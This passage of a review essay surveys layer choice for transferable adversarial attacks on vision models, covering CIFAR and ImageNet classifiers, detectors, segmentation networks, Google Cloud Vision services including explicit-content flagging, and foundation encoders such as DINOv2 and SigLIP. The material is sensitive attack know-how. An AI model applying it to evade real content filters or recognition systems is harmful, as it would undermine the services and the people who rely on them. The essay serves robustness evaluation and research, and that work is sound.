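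Commercial services often have their own labels, which makes clean accuracy impossible to compute. Lu and colleagues treated Google Cloud Vision's predictions on the clean images as correct and measured how far the predictions changed under attack. The clean score is therefore 100% by definition, and a change from a wrong prediction to a right one counts as damage. They used only 100 images per task because of the fees. A success rate near 50% on 100 images has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish similar layers.

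Even on a common scale, losing 40% of a detector's precision isn't the same as losing 40% of a classifier's accuracy, so the tester should compare the layers on each target separately before averaging. An average also depends on which targets are in it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* retested 12 attacks on 18 models from four types of neural network and found that the ranking of the attacks changed. If most of the targets are convolutional networks, the average will favour whichever layer works best against those.

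### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The best score in a sweep usually overstates how well that layer works, because part of its lead may be luck. If ten layers are equally effective and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.86 points, as for the aircraft classifier, the best of the ten will on average look about 2.9 points better than it is.

Scoring the same generator on new images removes the part of this error that comes from the choice of images, but the score may still reflect a lucky training run. To check that the layer itself is better, the tester has to train a new generator at that layer with a new seed.

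A sweep that uses the final target to choose the layer estimates the damage an attacker could do after trying every candidate layer on that target, even if the final test uses new images. An attacker who chooses among the same layers without that information can't expect to do better, so the result is an upper bound for a real black-box attack. The bound helps to judge how vulnerable a system might be, as long as the report says that the target was used to choose the layer. Estimating the damage from an attacker without access to the target requires testing on targets that weren't used in the choice.

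Published sweeps often don't clearly separate the tests used to compare layers from those used to report results. Lu and colleagues compared layers on detection and segmentation networks, using validation images from the VOC dataset, then reported their main results on the same dataset and some of the same networks. Zhang and colleagues also compared layers on the kinds of target for which they reported results.

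Zhao and colleagues' benchmark (journal version 2026) is one of the few broad evaluations to test layer choice under common settings. A middle stage of the network, conv3_x, always gave the best transfer, and the last stage did much worse. They used conv3_x for their main comparison. They judged the stages by success on target networks that were all trained on ImageNet, so the result is evidence only about cross-model transfer. They also compared whole stages, each containing several blocks, so a finer sweep could find a better layer within or near conv3_x.

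## Reading a sweep against classifiers trained on the same data

When the surrogate and the target were trained on the same data, transfer usually rises with attack depth, peaks at a layer before the class scores and then falls. The peak's position depends on the surrogate, the dataset, the loss and whether the tester counts every error or only the images that the target assigns to the chosen wrong class.

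### The first sweep

*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) reported the first systematic sweep. To make a target model classify a dog as a plane, the attack perturbs the dog image to reduce the Euclidean distance between its feature map and that of a plane image at the attacked layer. It picks the plane image from a small library, using the one whose features are furthest from the dog's. The attack ran for 10 steps with a budget of about 18.

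Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, with DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 as surrogates. They tested attacks built on each surrogate against the other and against ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 has 58 dense layers in four blocks, and each dense layer takes in the outputs of all the earlier ones in its block. The best layer to attack in DenseNet-121 was the 58th, just before the classification layer. In VGG-19 it was the ninth of 16 convolutional layers. Against ResNet-50, attacks on the best DenseNet-121 layer had a targeted success rate of 75.1%, compared with 42.5% for the best output attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the rates were 55.6% and 37.7%.

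On ImageNet, by contrast, DenseNet-121's early and middle layers transferred best to ResNet-50. The layer that Inkawhich and colleagues considered arguably the best was the 18th dense layer, if they numbered the layers as they did for CIFAR-10. Attacking it gave an error rate of 80.6%, compared with 47.8% for the best output attack. But the targeted success rate was only 2.6%, barely above the output attack's 2.3%, so attacking this layer mainly caused more errors. The targeted attack usually failed even on the surrogate, where it succeeded on 20.1% of images, compared with more than 99% on both CIFAR-10 surrogates, according to the paper's *Supplemental Material* (2019).

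The 2019 paper also plots a targeted transfer rate, which counts only the images that already succeeded on the surrogate. For the ImageNet attack this was 8.6%, more than three times the targeted success rate. It is a poor guide to the best layer because its denominator changes with depth, so a layer where the attack rarely works on the surrogate can still have a high transfer rate. It also excludes images that ResNet-50 assigned to the chosen class but the surrogate did not. These were about a third of the targeted successes on ResNet-50, since 20.1% of images succeeded on the surrogate and 8.6% of those is only 1.7% of all images.

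### Three ImageNet surrogates

In 2020, Inkawhich and colleagues replaced the single picture with their auxiliary classifiers and ran the sweep on three ImageNet surrogates, testing the attacks from each on the other two networks. They trained 380 auxiliary classifiers, one for each of 10 classes at each of 38 layers. Each attack had a perturbation budget of 16 and ran for 10 steps. It started from an image that both the surrogate and the test network classified correctly, and aimed for one of the other nine classes.

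The best loss for targeted success combined the auxiliary classifier with a distance term. Its best layers were:

| Surrogate | Best attacked layer | Average targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 42nd of 58 dense layers, at the end of the third block | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | 12th of 16 blocks | 18% |
| VGG-19 | 14th of 16 convolutional layers | 2.3% |

This attack beat the best earlier one by 32 points in targeted success and 14 points in error rate when transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. From VGG-19 to ResNet-50, it gained 15 points in error rate but only 2 in targeted success. A surrogate can therefore help an attacker cause errors but barely help them cause a specific error.

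The sweep provides little evidence about layers close to the pixels. It started at the eighth dense layer of DenseNet-121, the fourth block of ResNet-50 and the ninth convolutional layer of VGG-19. Inkawhich and colleagues left out the first part of VGG-19 because disturbing it had very little effect on classification. When they report that attacks on early layers cause many errors, "early" means a quarter of the way into ResNet-50 and halfway through VGG-19's convolutional layers.

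The uneven spacing of the layers also distorts the curves. In DenseNet-121, one step along the horizontal axis covers from 2 to 12 dense layers, so the width of a peak on the plot may not reflect how many layers it spans.

Attacks that didn't aim for a particular wrong class gave broadly similar results. Inkawhich and colleagues built these attacks on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-19. At the best layers, attacks using their strongest loss overall caused an average error rate of 37% with a budget of 4 and 79% with a budget of 8. These rates were 9 and 27 percentage points higher than those of the best output attack. The layers that worked best for targeted attacks also worked well here, though not always best.

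To check whether the 10 classes were unusual, Inkawhich and colleagues trained auxiliary classifiers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at the best layer of DenseNet-121 and of ResNet-50. They left out VGG-19 because of its poor results. With wrong classes chosen at random as targets, the average targeted success rates were about 30% for DenseNet-121 and 20% for ResNet-50, close to the 34% and 18% for 10 classes. This supports the size of the effect but doesn't confirm the position of the peak, because they trained the full set of classifiers at only one layer per surrogate.

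The large lead over output attacks needs more caution, because the output attack in the 2020 comparison was probably far from the strongest available. In the 1,000-class test from ResNet-50 to VGG-19, the feature attack reached 15.9% and a 10-step output attack reached 1.3%. Wang and colleagues later ran targeted attacks for 300 steps, and an output attack that directly raises the chosen class's score reached 22.8% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. The targets and test images differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the two methods.

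Wang and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the output scores. On VGG-16, an attack that adjusts features in a middle layer had a success rate of only 11.5%, about half that of the output attack.

### Disruption inside the surrogate and the target

Because all three networks had auxiliary classifiers, Inkawhich and colleagues could follow a perturbation through the target as well as the surrogate. At each layer they measured

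disruption = g_t(a') − g_t(a)

with g_t taken from that layer's own auxiliary classifier. If its estimate for the chosen class rises from 2% to 72%, the disruption is 70 points.

Attacks on the best layers caused high disruption throughout both networks, unlike attacks on the earliest or last layers. Perturbations from the surrogates DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 disrupted some target layers by up to about 80 points, while those from VGG-19 never exceeded about 40. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that this is why VGG-19 was such a weak surrogate.

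Not all of these readings are independent evidence. At the attacked layer of the surrogate, the attack directly raises the quantity used to measure disruption. Near the target's output, the auxiliary classifiers largely agree with the target's own prediction, so high disruption there is almost the same as targeted success. Readings from the middle of the target are more informative, because neither the attack nor the success rate determines them in advance.

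### The inflection-point hypothesis

Inkawhich and colleagues explain the peak by proposing that features change with depth from task-specific ones, which other good networks are likely to share, to model-specific ones, which suit only the surrogate's own output. An attack on a layer before the change acts on features that don't yet represent the chosen class, and an attack on a layer after it alters features that the target may lack. Targeted success would then peak at the layer where the features change.

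In support, they compared the auxiliary classifiers' class probabilities with the surrogate's on 500 images and found that agreement rose sharply after the best layer. In DenseNet-121, heat maps of the pixels that most affected the auxiliary classifiers narrowed near the best layer, from large areas to the regions that mattered at the output. They also compared the number of small attack steps an image needed to reach 99.9% confidence in another class with the number it needed for its own class. By this measure, classes were much less separate in VGG-19 than in the other two networks.

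All of these observations depend on the auxiliary classifiers, which the attack also uses. These classifiers had hidden layers of the same size at every depth. Early in a network, class information may be present but too hard for such a small classifier to extract. The left side of the peak could mark the depth at which a classifier of that size can extract it. Training smaller and larger auxiliary classifiers would test this. If the peak moved, its position would depend on the size of the classifiers as well as on the surrogate's features.

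The rise in agreement with the surrogate's output may simply reflect the auxiliary classifiers becoming more accurate with depth, since two accurate classifiers agree on most images. A better test would also compare the auxiliary classifiers with a second, independently trained network. If the layers after the peak are model-specific, agreement with the surrogate should grow faster there than agreement with the second network. Equal growth would count against that hypothesis.

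The hypothesis also predicts that changing the loss should not move the peak if the surrogate and targets stay the same. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) provides an approximate test. Its loss matches statistics of the perturbed image's features to those of a picture of the chosen class, ignoring where in the image the features occur. The experiments attacked the same three ImageNet architectures and Inception-v3, with 20 steps and a budget of about 18. The table gives the best layer in each experiment, counted from the input.

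| Loss | DenseNet-121 (58 dense layers) | ResNet-50 (16 blocks) | VGG-19 (16 convolutional layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to one picture (Inkawhich and colleagues, 2019) | 18 | not tested | not tested |
| Auxiliary classifier and distance (Inkawhich and colleagues, 2020) | 42 | 12 | 14 |
| Matched statistics, random wrong class (Gao and colleagues) | 56 | 12 | 13 |
| Matched statistics, class ranked second for the image (Gao and colleagues) | 54 | 15 | final pooling layer |

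For random wrong classes, the peak barely moves in ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which fits the hypothesis. In DenseNet-121 it moves from the end of the third block almost to the end of the fourth. The experiments also differed in budget, number of steps and choice of classes, so the loss may not be the only cause. But if changing the attack settings moves the peak by 14 dense layers, it can't directly mark a fixed point inside DenseNet-121. The 2019 figure is weaker evidence because that attack's targeted success was so low.

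The last row is less certain because, in an appendix, Gao and colleagues list the layers from the row above for both settings. They also call the best layers of ResNet-50 and VGG-19 "middle" layers, which can mislead because the 15th of 16 blocks is close to the output.

The choice of wrong class affects the success rate far more than the shape of the curve. When Gao and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 using the same DenseNet-121 layer each time, the best loss they tested succeeded 38.0% of the time for the class ranked second, 11.2% for the class ranked 100th and 1.7% for the class ranked last. So if two sweeps choose the class by different rules, at most the shapes of their curves can be compared.

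On CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121's peak is at its last dense layer, possibly because the network hardly develops model-specific features before its output when the task is easy. But if any peak counts as the inflection point, no sweep can refute the hypothesis. Testing it requires a separate measure of where features stop being shared. For instance, a tester could train several networks on the same data and check, layer by layer, how well one network's features predict another's. If the predictions worsened well before or well after the peak, the hypothesis would be wrong.

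### The same curve for every target

Inkawhich and colleagues found in both papers that the curve for a given surrogate had the same shape whichever target they used. They conclude from this in the 2020 paper that a surrogate's best layer will be the same for any target architecture. If so, a tester could find that layer with freely available networks and then use it to attack a secret network.

The evidence is fairly consistent but narrow. The CIFAR-10 sweeps compared two targets for each of two surrogates, and the 2020 sweep compared two targets for each of three. All the targets came from the same three convolutional networks: DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Gao and colleagues added Inception-v3, compared three targets for each of four surrogates, and again saw similar curves. None of these sweeps included a transformer, and the two ImageNet papers that compared several targets used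 no other dataset. The 2019 supplement covers more targets on photographs of house numbers, including MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, but it tests only one or two layers per surrogate, too few to establish the shape of a curve.

Similar curves also don't prove that the networks share the attacked features. If an attack at some layer barely changes the surrogate's features, it will probably fail on every target. Plotting the surrogate's success rate alongside the target curves helps separate the two explanations. If success stays level on the surrogate but falls on all the targets, the attack must be transferring less well.

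All three papers describe the similarity of the curves without quantifying it. One useful measure is how many percentage points of success a tester loses by choosing the layer on a different target. Suppose that attacks on three layers succeed on 20%, 34% and 30% of images against target A, and on 12%, 25% and 27% against target B. The best layers differ, but a tester who uses A's best layer against B loses only 2 points. If the middle layer had succeeded on 10% of B's images, the loss would be 17 points. This loss matters more than small differences between neighbouring layers.

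### Inception-v3 and adversarially trained targets

Luo, Ge and Wang (2025) found that the target's training can change the curve. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, they attacked Inception-v3, whose layers run from Conv1a to Conv4a and then from Mixed5b to Mixed7c. Their attack weights each feature by its importance to the correct class, averaged over 30 altered copies of the image, and lowers the weighted sum. They ran it for 10 steps on 1,000 images with a budget of 16, without aiming for a particular wrong class.

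The success rate against normally trained networks rose with depth, then dropped clearly after Mixed6a. The rate against adversarially trained networks, which had learned from adversarial examples as well as clean images, fell slightly after Conv4a and clearly after Mixed6a. Luo and colleagues chose Mixed5b as a compromise. In their main results, attacks at that layer succeeded 78% to 87% of the time on four normally trained convolutional networks and 32% to 51% of the time on three adversarially trained ones.

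Two of the adversarially trained targets are Inception-v3 networks, like the surrogate, yet the best layer for attacking them is earlier than the best layer for attacking normally trained networks with other architectures. The best layer across architectures may therefore not be the best across training methods, so a tester who expects an adversarially trained target should include one when choosing the layer. In this sweep, ignoring this difference would have weakened the attack only slightly.

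The best layer for attacking the surrogate can be far from the best layer for transfer. In an earlier sweep on Inception-v3, *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) compares six layers, using another loss that weights features by importance. Attacks on Mixed6a and Mixed7a did the most damage to the surrogate, but attacks on the layers labelled Mix4a and Mix5b transferred best. The paper's explanation is that features from shallow layers have less influence on the output, and that attacks on deep layers overfit to the surrogate. *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* (2022) tests five single layers in each of Inception-v3 and VGG-16, and reports the best transfer from a middle layer in both.

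Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 seem to work best at a later layer. Gao and colleagues found the best transfer from Mixed6c for random wrong classes and from Mixed7a for the class ranked second, though the same doubt applies to the second setting. A later layer fits the goal of a targeted attack, which needs features that resemble a particular class, whereas any strong disturbance may cause an untargeted error. The losses also differed, so isolating the effect of the goal would require running both kinds of attack with closely matched losses.

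Large benchmarks from 2026 add little detail to these curves. Wang and colleagues report one result per attack and target, so their results don't show the effect of depth. Zhao and colleagues vary the layer, but only by whole stages.

The best depth also depends on what the attack does at the chosen layer. The attack in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) adds random noise to one layer's features, rather than computing a loss there, to make the perturbation less dependent on the surrogate. For all four convolutional surrogates, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, average transfer was best with noise at the first layer. The best position varied among four transformer surrogates, and for ViT-B/16 it was block 5. These results don't show where to place a feature-disruption loss, even for the same surrogate.

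## Reading a sweep against new image domains and new vision tasks

The trade-off hypothesis predicts that the best layer to attack moves towards the input when the target works on different images from the surrogate or gives a different kind of output. Sweeps over image domains largely match this prediction, but sweeps over tasks do not. When the target contains the surrogate's own encoder, attacking the last layer can damage every task at once.

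### One sweep against classifiers and detectors

Jia and colleagues scored the same attack on two classifiers, Inception-v3 and DenseNet, and two object detectors, RetinaNet and YOLOv3. They applied the dispersion loss at three depths of VGG-16 and of ResNet-152, a residual network with 50 blocks. They attacked 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set with a budget of 16. The table gives accuracy (%) for the classifiers and mean average precision for the detectors, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

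| Surrogate and attacked layer | Position | Inception-v3 | DenseNet | RetinaNet | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, shallow (conv1.2) | 2nd of 13 convolutional layers | 52.5 | 29.3 | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| VGG-16, middle (conv3.3) | 7th of 13 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 18.3 | 33.8 |
| VGG-16, deep (conv5.1) | 11th of 13 | 35.5 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, shallow (conv1) | before the first block | 53.7 | 63.1 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
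| ResNet-152, middle (conv3.8.3) | 11th of 50 blocks | 25.8 | 34.7 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152, deep (conv5.3.3) | 50th of 50 blocks | 28.4 | 41.5 | 20.5 | 38.5 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that attacking middle layers does the most damage to both kinds of target. This holds for five of the eight pairs of surrogate and target. VGG-16's shallow layer was the best of the three against DenseNet. ResNet-152's deep layer was the best against both detectors, and its middle layer was the worst against RetinaNet.

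With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, attacking the middle layer worked best against both classifiers, and attacking the last block worked best against both detectors. This is the opposite of what should happen if late layers were tied to the surrogate's task, since attacks on them would then lose most of their strength against detectors. With VGG-16, the middle layer was best against both detectors and one classifier, and the shallow layer was best against the other classifier. For both surrogates, the best layer against each detector was at least as deep as the best layer against either classifier.

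The classifier accuracies were measured on 1,000 images, so their standard errors are about 1.5 points. The shallow layer's 5.3-point lead against DenseNet is therefore probably real, but ResNet-152's middle layer leads its deep layer by only 2.6 points against Inception-v3, which could be chance. The comparison also gives no clean scores for the detectors, so a tester can compare layers within a column but can't convert the columns to a common scale of damage.

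Three layers are also too few to locate a peak. The "middle" layer is just over halfway through VGG-16's convolutional layers, but only about a fifth of the way through ResNet-152's blocks. The next layer tested in ResNet-152 is the last block, so the sweep skips all 36 blocks of the fourth stage, and the best layer against the detectors could be among them.

### Could similar backbones explain the result?

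A detector usually has a backbone, which extracts features much as a classifier does, and further layers that predict boxes from those features. In their later paper, Lu and colleagues list ResNet-50 as RetinaNet's backbone and DarkNet-53 as YOLOv3's. If the earlier sweep used the same models, RetinaNet's late features may be more like ResNet-152's than Inception-v3's are, even though RetinaNet has a different task. This would fit the deep layer's larger lead over the middle layer against RetinaNet (9.0 points) than against YOLOv3 (3.1 points).

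Neither paper tests this explanation, and other results from Lu and colleagues count somewhat against it. If similar backbones mattered most, attacks on ResNet-152's output should beat attacks on VGG-16's output whenever the detector has a ResNet backbone. On images from the COCO dataset, they did worse:

| Detector with a ResNet-50 backbone | Output attack on VGG-16 | Output attack on ResNet-152 |
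|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 5.7 | 8.8 |

These are mean average precisions after 100 steps. The explanation remains possible, because VGG-16 may be the better surrogate overall and an output attack isn't the same as a dispersion attack on the last block. A direct test would sweep one surrogate against several copies of a detector that differ only in their backbones. If the best layer moved towards the output for the copy whose backbone most resembled the surrogate, backbone similarity would matter more than the task.

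### A finer sweep of VGG-16

Lu and colleagues attacked more of VGG-16's convolutional layers and measured the damage to two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and two segmentation networks, DeepLabv3 and FCN. On VOC validation images, attacks on the middle layers lowered all four models' scores more than attacks near either end of the network. They chose conv3.3, the middle layer of the earlier sweep, for their main experiments.

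The results for detectors and segmentation models agree, which suggests that a tester who expects either kind of target can start in the middle of VGG-16. But the sweep included no classifiers as targets, so it can't show whether the best layer differs between classification and these tasks. It also used only VGG-16 as the surrogate, and with ResNet-152, attacks on detectors worked best from a deep layer.

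The peak may also depend on the loss. Lu and colleagues take the larger drop in standard deviation at the middle layers as a possible guide for choosing a layer, but it may only mean that the dispersion loss has the most room to reduce standard deviation there, whether or not different tasks share those features. Repeating the sweep with a cosine or distance loss would help to separate the two explanations, because a peak caused by shared features should stay at the same layers when the loss changes.

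### Output attacks also damage other tasks

An attack on the surrogate's class scores acts even later in the network than an attack on its last feature layer. If late attacks were tied to ImageNet's labels, attacking the class scores should hardly affect an object detector. This is easy to check in Lu and colleagues' results on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, because they score each target against its own predictions on the clean images, so every clean score is 100. Both attacks compared below used VGG-16, a budget of 16 and 100 steps of size 4.

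| Target | Backbone | Output attack | Dispersion attack on conv3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 18.7 | 17.0 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| SSD | MobileNet | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| DeepLabv3 | ResNet-101 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| FCN | ResNet-101 | 15.1 | 12.4 |

The dispersion attack does more damage on every target, but the output attack already does most of that damage. The perturbation it makes to spoil VGG-16's class scores also spoils boxes and pixel labels. There is no random-noise control, though, so some of the damage may come from the size of the perturbation alone.

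The middle layer's advantage is also smaller than the paper's headline figure. Over all surrogates, detectors and images from COCO and VOC, the dispersion attack left an average precision of 12.8, compared with 16.7 for the strongest competitor, an output attack with random image transformations. But the 16.7 combines runs of 20 steps with runs of 100. The 100-step runs alone average 14.7, so at equal step counts the lead shrinks from 3.9 points to about 2.

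### Google Cloud Vision

Jia and colleagues also attacked four commercial Google services, which label images, locate objects, flag explicit content and read text. They attacked one layer per surrogate, conv3.3 in VGG-16 and conv3.8.3 in ResNet-152, and used 100 images from each dataset. They also ran two output attacks for comparison, and the table gives the result of whichever did more damage on each measure. Every score is again 100 before the attack.

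| Service and measure | VGG-16, output | VGG-16, dispersion | ResNet-152, output | ResNet-152, dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels, accuracy | 39 | 23 | 37 | 25 |
| Objects, average precision | 36.5 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 33.3 |
| Explicit content, accuracy | 57 | 35 | 60 | 31 |
| Text location, average precision | 29.9 | 20.9 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
| Words read correctly (%) | 15.9 | 4.1 | 15.1 | 9.5 |

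The dispersion attack does more damage in nine of the ten comparisons. This is good evidence that perturbations made with a public ImageNet classifier can transfer to services whose architecture and training data are secret, including one that reads text. It isn't evidence about depth, because the test included no other layer. ResNet-152's last block would have been worth trying on the object service, since it had worked better than the middle layer against both open-source detectors.

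The comparison with output attacks is also uneven. Those attacks ran for only 20 steps, and Lu and colleagues' results on open-source detectors show that longer runs can be much stronger. The dispersion attack used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value. With only 100 images, the 16-point gap between the VGG-16 attacks on image labels has a standard error of about 6 points if we treat the two results as independent. The 2-point gap between the two surrogates on the same service is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

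### A sweep over image domains

Zhang and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the images. They trained generators with the cosine loss against shallow, middle and deep layers of VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. They tested the generators on three groups of classifiers: ImageNet networks, the nine fine-grained classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft, and coarse-grained classifiers for four datasets with broader categories. Those datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN, which contains photographed house-number digits.

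For ResNet-152, the most effective layers were in the order that the trade-off hypothesis predicts:

| Targets | Most effective layer | Position in ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | Conv5_3 | 50th of 50 blocks |
| Fine-grained classifiers | Conv3_8 | 11th of 50 |
| Coarse-grained classifiers | Conv2_3 | 3rd of 50 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar tendency across their surrogates, and their results are the clearest support for the hypothesis in any published sweep. Attacks on shallow and middle layers transferred better to other domains, while attacks on deep layers transferred better within ImageNet. They conclude that low-level features are more alike across domains than high-level features are.

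The result within ImageNet is harder to reconcile with other work. Zhao and colleagues, who used per-image attacks, found that attacks on the last stage transferred much worse than attacks on a middle one. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the loss and the use of a generator. Zhang and colleagues' main ImageNet averages also include the surrogate. If the averages in the sweep do too, part of the deep layer's lead may reflect damage to the surrogate rather than transfer.

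The coarse-grained and fine-grained groups differ in image size as well as subject. Images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN are 32 by 32 pixels and those in STL-10 are 96 by 96, while the bird, car and aircraft images are 448 by 448. Zhang and colleagues point out that pixel values are also normalised differently in the two groups. A generator trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels might learn large patterns when it attacks a deep layer and small ones when it attacks a shallow layer. Only the small patterns would fit into a 32-pixel image, so the shallow layer could do better because of image size, even if its features were no more general.

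A tester can check this by enlarging the small photographs and attacking a classifier trained on the enlarged versions. If the best layer moved deeper, image size would be part of the explanation. If it stayed near the input, the case for general low-level features would be stronger.

Group averages can also hide large differences between datasets. The generator trained against VGG-16's middle layer cut accuracy from 74.3% to 22.5% on CIFAR-100, but only from 96.0% to 90.4% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The coarse-grained average therefore reflects the attack's effect on CIFAR-100 much better than its effect on SVHN. Someone testing a digit reader should look at SVHN separately, and check that any gap between layers is larger than the variation from retraining the generator.

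The surrogate has to suit the domain too. A generator trained against DenseNet-169 reduced the average accuracy of the fine-grained classifiers (birds, cars and aircraft) to 29.2%, compared with 51.1% for one trained against VGG-16. VGG-16 was the better surrogate for the coarse-grained group, where it reduced accuracy to 59.9%, compared with 66.7% for DenseNet-169. A tester who changed only the layer would have missed the 22-point gain on the fine-grained group.

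### Why dispersion reduction looked weak at a budget of 10

The same paper by Zhang and colleagues tests dispersion reduction at a budget of 10, using the 100 steps of size 4 that Lu and colleagues recommend. The average accuracies below are for attacks crafted on VGG-16. The ImageNet row covers six other networks.

| Targets | Clean | Output attack | Dispersion | Cosine generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
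| ImageNet classifiers | 74.8 | 45.2 | 63.4 | 28.7 |
| Fine-grained classifiers | 90.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 51.1 |
| Coarse-grained classifiers | 85.4 | 74.2 | 69.3 | 59.9 |

The dispersion attack is far weaker than the generator in every row. On the fine-grained group, other surrogates helped only a little, with averages of 85.7% for VGG-19, 83.3% for ResNet-152 and 80.8% for DenseNet-169.

Dispersion is 18 points behind the output attack on ImageNet and 2 points behind on the fine-grained group, but 5 points ahead on the coarse-grained group, where it also leads by 4 to 6 points with the other three surrogates. This fits the idea that attacks on class scores lose more strength than feature attacks do when the labels and images are unfamiliar. The evidence is indirect, because the two attacks differ in their loss as well as their depth.

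The dispersion attack's weak result on ImageNet conflicts with the earlier sweep. Jia and colleagues' attack on VGG-16's middle layer left Inception-v3 with 28.7% accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues' dispersion attack on VGG-16 left it with 69.2%. Jia and colleagues used a larger budget, 16 instead of 10, which must account for some of the difference. They also used the Adam optimiser, which may account for more. A tester who gets poor results from the dispersion loss should therefore try another optimiser before concluding that the layer is wrong.

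### A loss over the whole layer may reach only a few channels

A layer's score in a sweep depends partly on which few channels happen to dominate the loss there, so the attack may not test the layer's features as a whole, as a sweep assumes it does. *NAT* found that a distance loss left about 83% of the channels in one VGG-16 layer largely unaffected.

*NAT* proposes that the transfer of such an attack is limited by how much the target relies on the dominant pattern, in this case a circular texture. Its results on birds, cars and aircraft fit this account. The experiments compare a generator trained on the whole layer with one trained on a single channel of that layer, at a budget of 10. The figures are average accuracies for the three classifiers with each backbone.

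| Backbone of the targets | Distance loss on the whole layer | Distance loss on one channel |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.1 | 30.2 |
| SENet154 | 59.9 | 40.7 |
| SE-ResNet101 | 66.1 | 51.9 |

The whole-layer attack was stronger against ResNet-50 but much weaker against the other two designs. Across all nine classifiers, average accuracy was 40.9% under the single-channel attack and 50.1% under the whole-layer attack. The single-channel attack also did better on ImageNet targets that differ more from VGG-16. It caused an error rate of 25.0% on transformers, compared with 15.5% for the whole-layer distance loss, and 53.6% on hybrid and efficiency-oriented networks, compared with 35.4%.

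The attacked layer is the same in all these comparisons, so a 9-point gap between two layers in an ordinary sweep might come from the channels that the loss weighted most heavily. Plotting how far each channel moves is a quick way to check. If a handful of channels account for nearly all the change, the sweep has compared those channels and provides little information about the rest of the layer.

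Zhang and colleagues address a related problem by giving more weight to positions in the feature map where the average across channels is large, which tends to pick out the main object. With VGG-16, this lowered accuracy from 51.1% to 40.7% on the fine-grained group, but only from 59.9% to 59.7% on the coarse-grained group. The effect of changing the loss can therefore depend heavily on the image domain.

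Attacking single channels at every depth would take a lot of compute. *NAT* first trained 512 generators, one per channel, on about 3% of ImageNet's training images. At 15 minutes each, that took 128 hours for one layer. It then selected 40 of them and trained those on the full dataset. The selection didn't depend much on having a second network. With 40 attempts per image, choosing the channels on DenseNet-121 gave a 96.2% error rate on convolutional targets, and choosing them on VGG-16 itself gave 95.6%. *NAT* attacked only the layer that earlier work had recommended, so it is unknown whether single-channel attacks would work better at an earlier or a later one.

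### Encoders that several tasks share

Many vision systems now start from a public encoder, a large network that turns an image into general-purpose features, and add a small head for each task. If a tester uses the same encoder as the surrogate, the target contains the surrogate's weights, so the test is very different from attacking a detector with an unrelated classifier as the surrogate.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels. For each image, DINOv2 outputs one vector for each small region, called a patch token, and one for the whole image, called the class token. The attack subtracts the average features of a set of training images, then lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features. Without the subtraction, features common to all images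 could keep the similarity high.

They trained one head for classification and one for segmentation on the VOC dataset and kept the encoder frozen. The perturbations were small, typically changing each pixel value by about 2.5 levels. The table gives the results for the smallest DINOv2 model.

| What the attack acts on | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 96.3 | 81.4 |
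| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Both kinds of token | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| The classifier's output | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| The segmentation network's output | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The attack on the patch tokens uses neither head, yet it comes close to the best attack on each task. Even the attack on the classifier's output reduces segmentation overlap by three quarters. When two heads use the same final features, disrupting those features harms both, so attacking a late layer can work across tasks.

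The attack also damages text output. PaliGemma, which answers questions about images, combines an encoder called SigLIP with a much larger language model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only SigLIP, with perturbations of the same strength. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions about numbers. Since guessing gets many yes-or-no questions right, the smaller drop there doesn't necessarily mean that the system still interpreted the image correctly.

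In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked the encoder's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. In preliminary tests, attacking the last layer's attention worked best, and attacking earlier layers worked slightly less well. They don't quantify the difference, so the result supports starting at the last layer but gives no reason to rule out the others.

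Silva and colleagues' main results suggest that the choice of features within a late layer can matter as much as depth. They compared the attack on attention with one on the encoder's final embedding, the features used for the task.

| Task and encoder | Measure | Clean | Attention attack | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-B/16 | images misclassified through the attack (%) | none | 86.4 | 97.9 |
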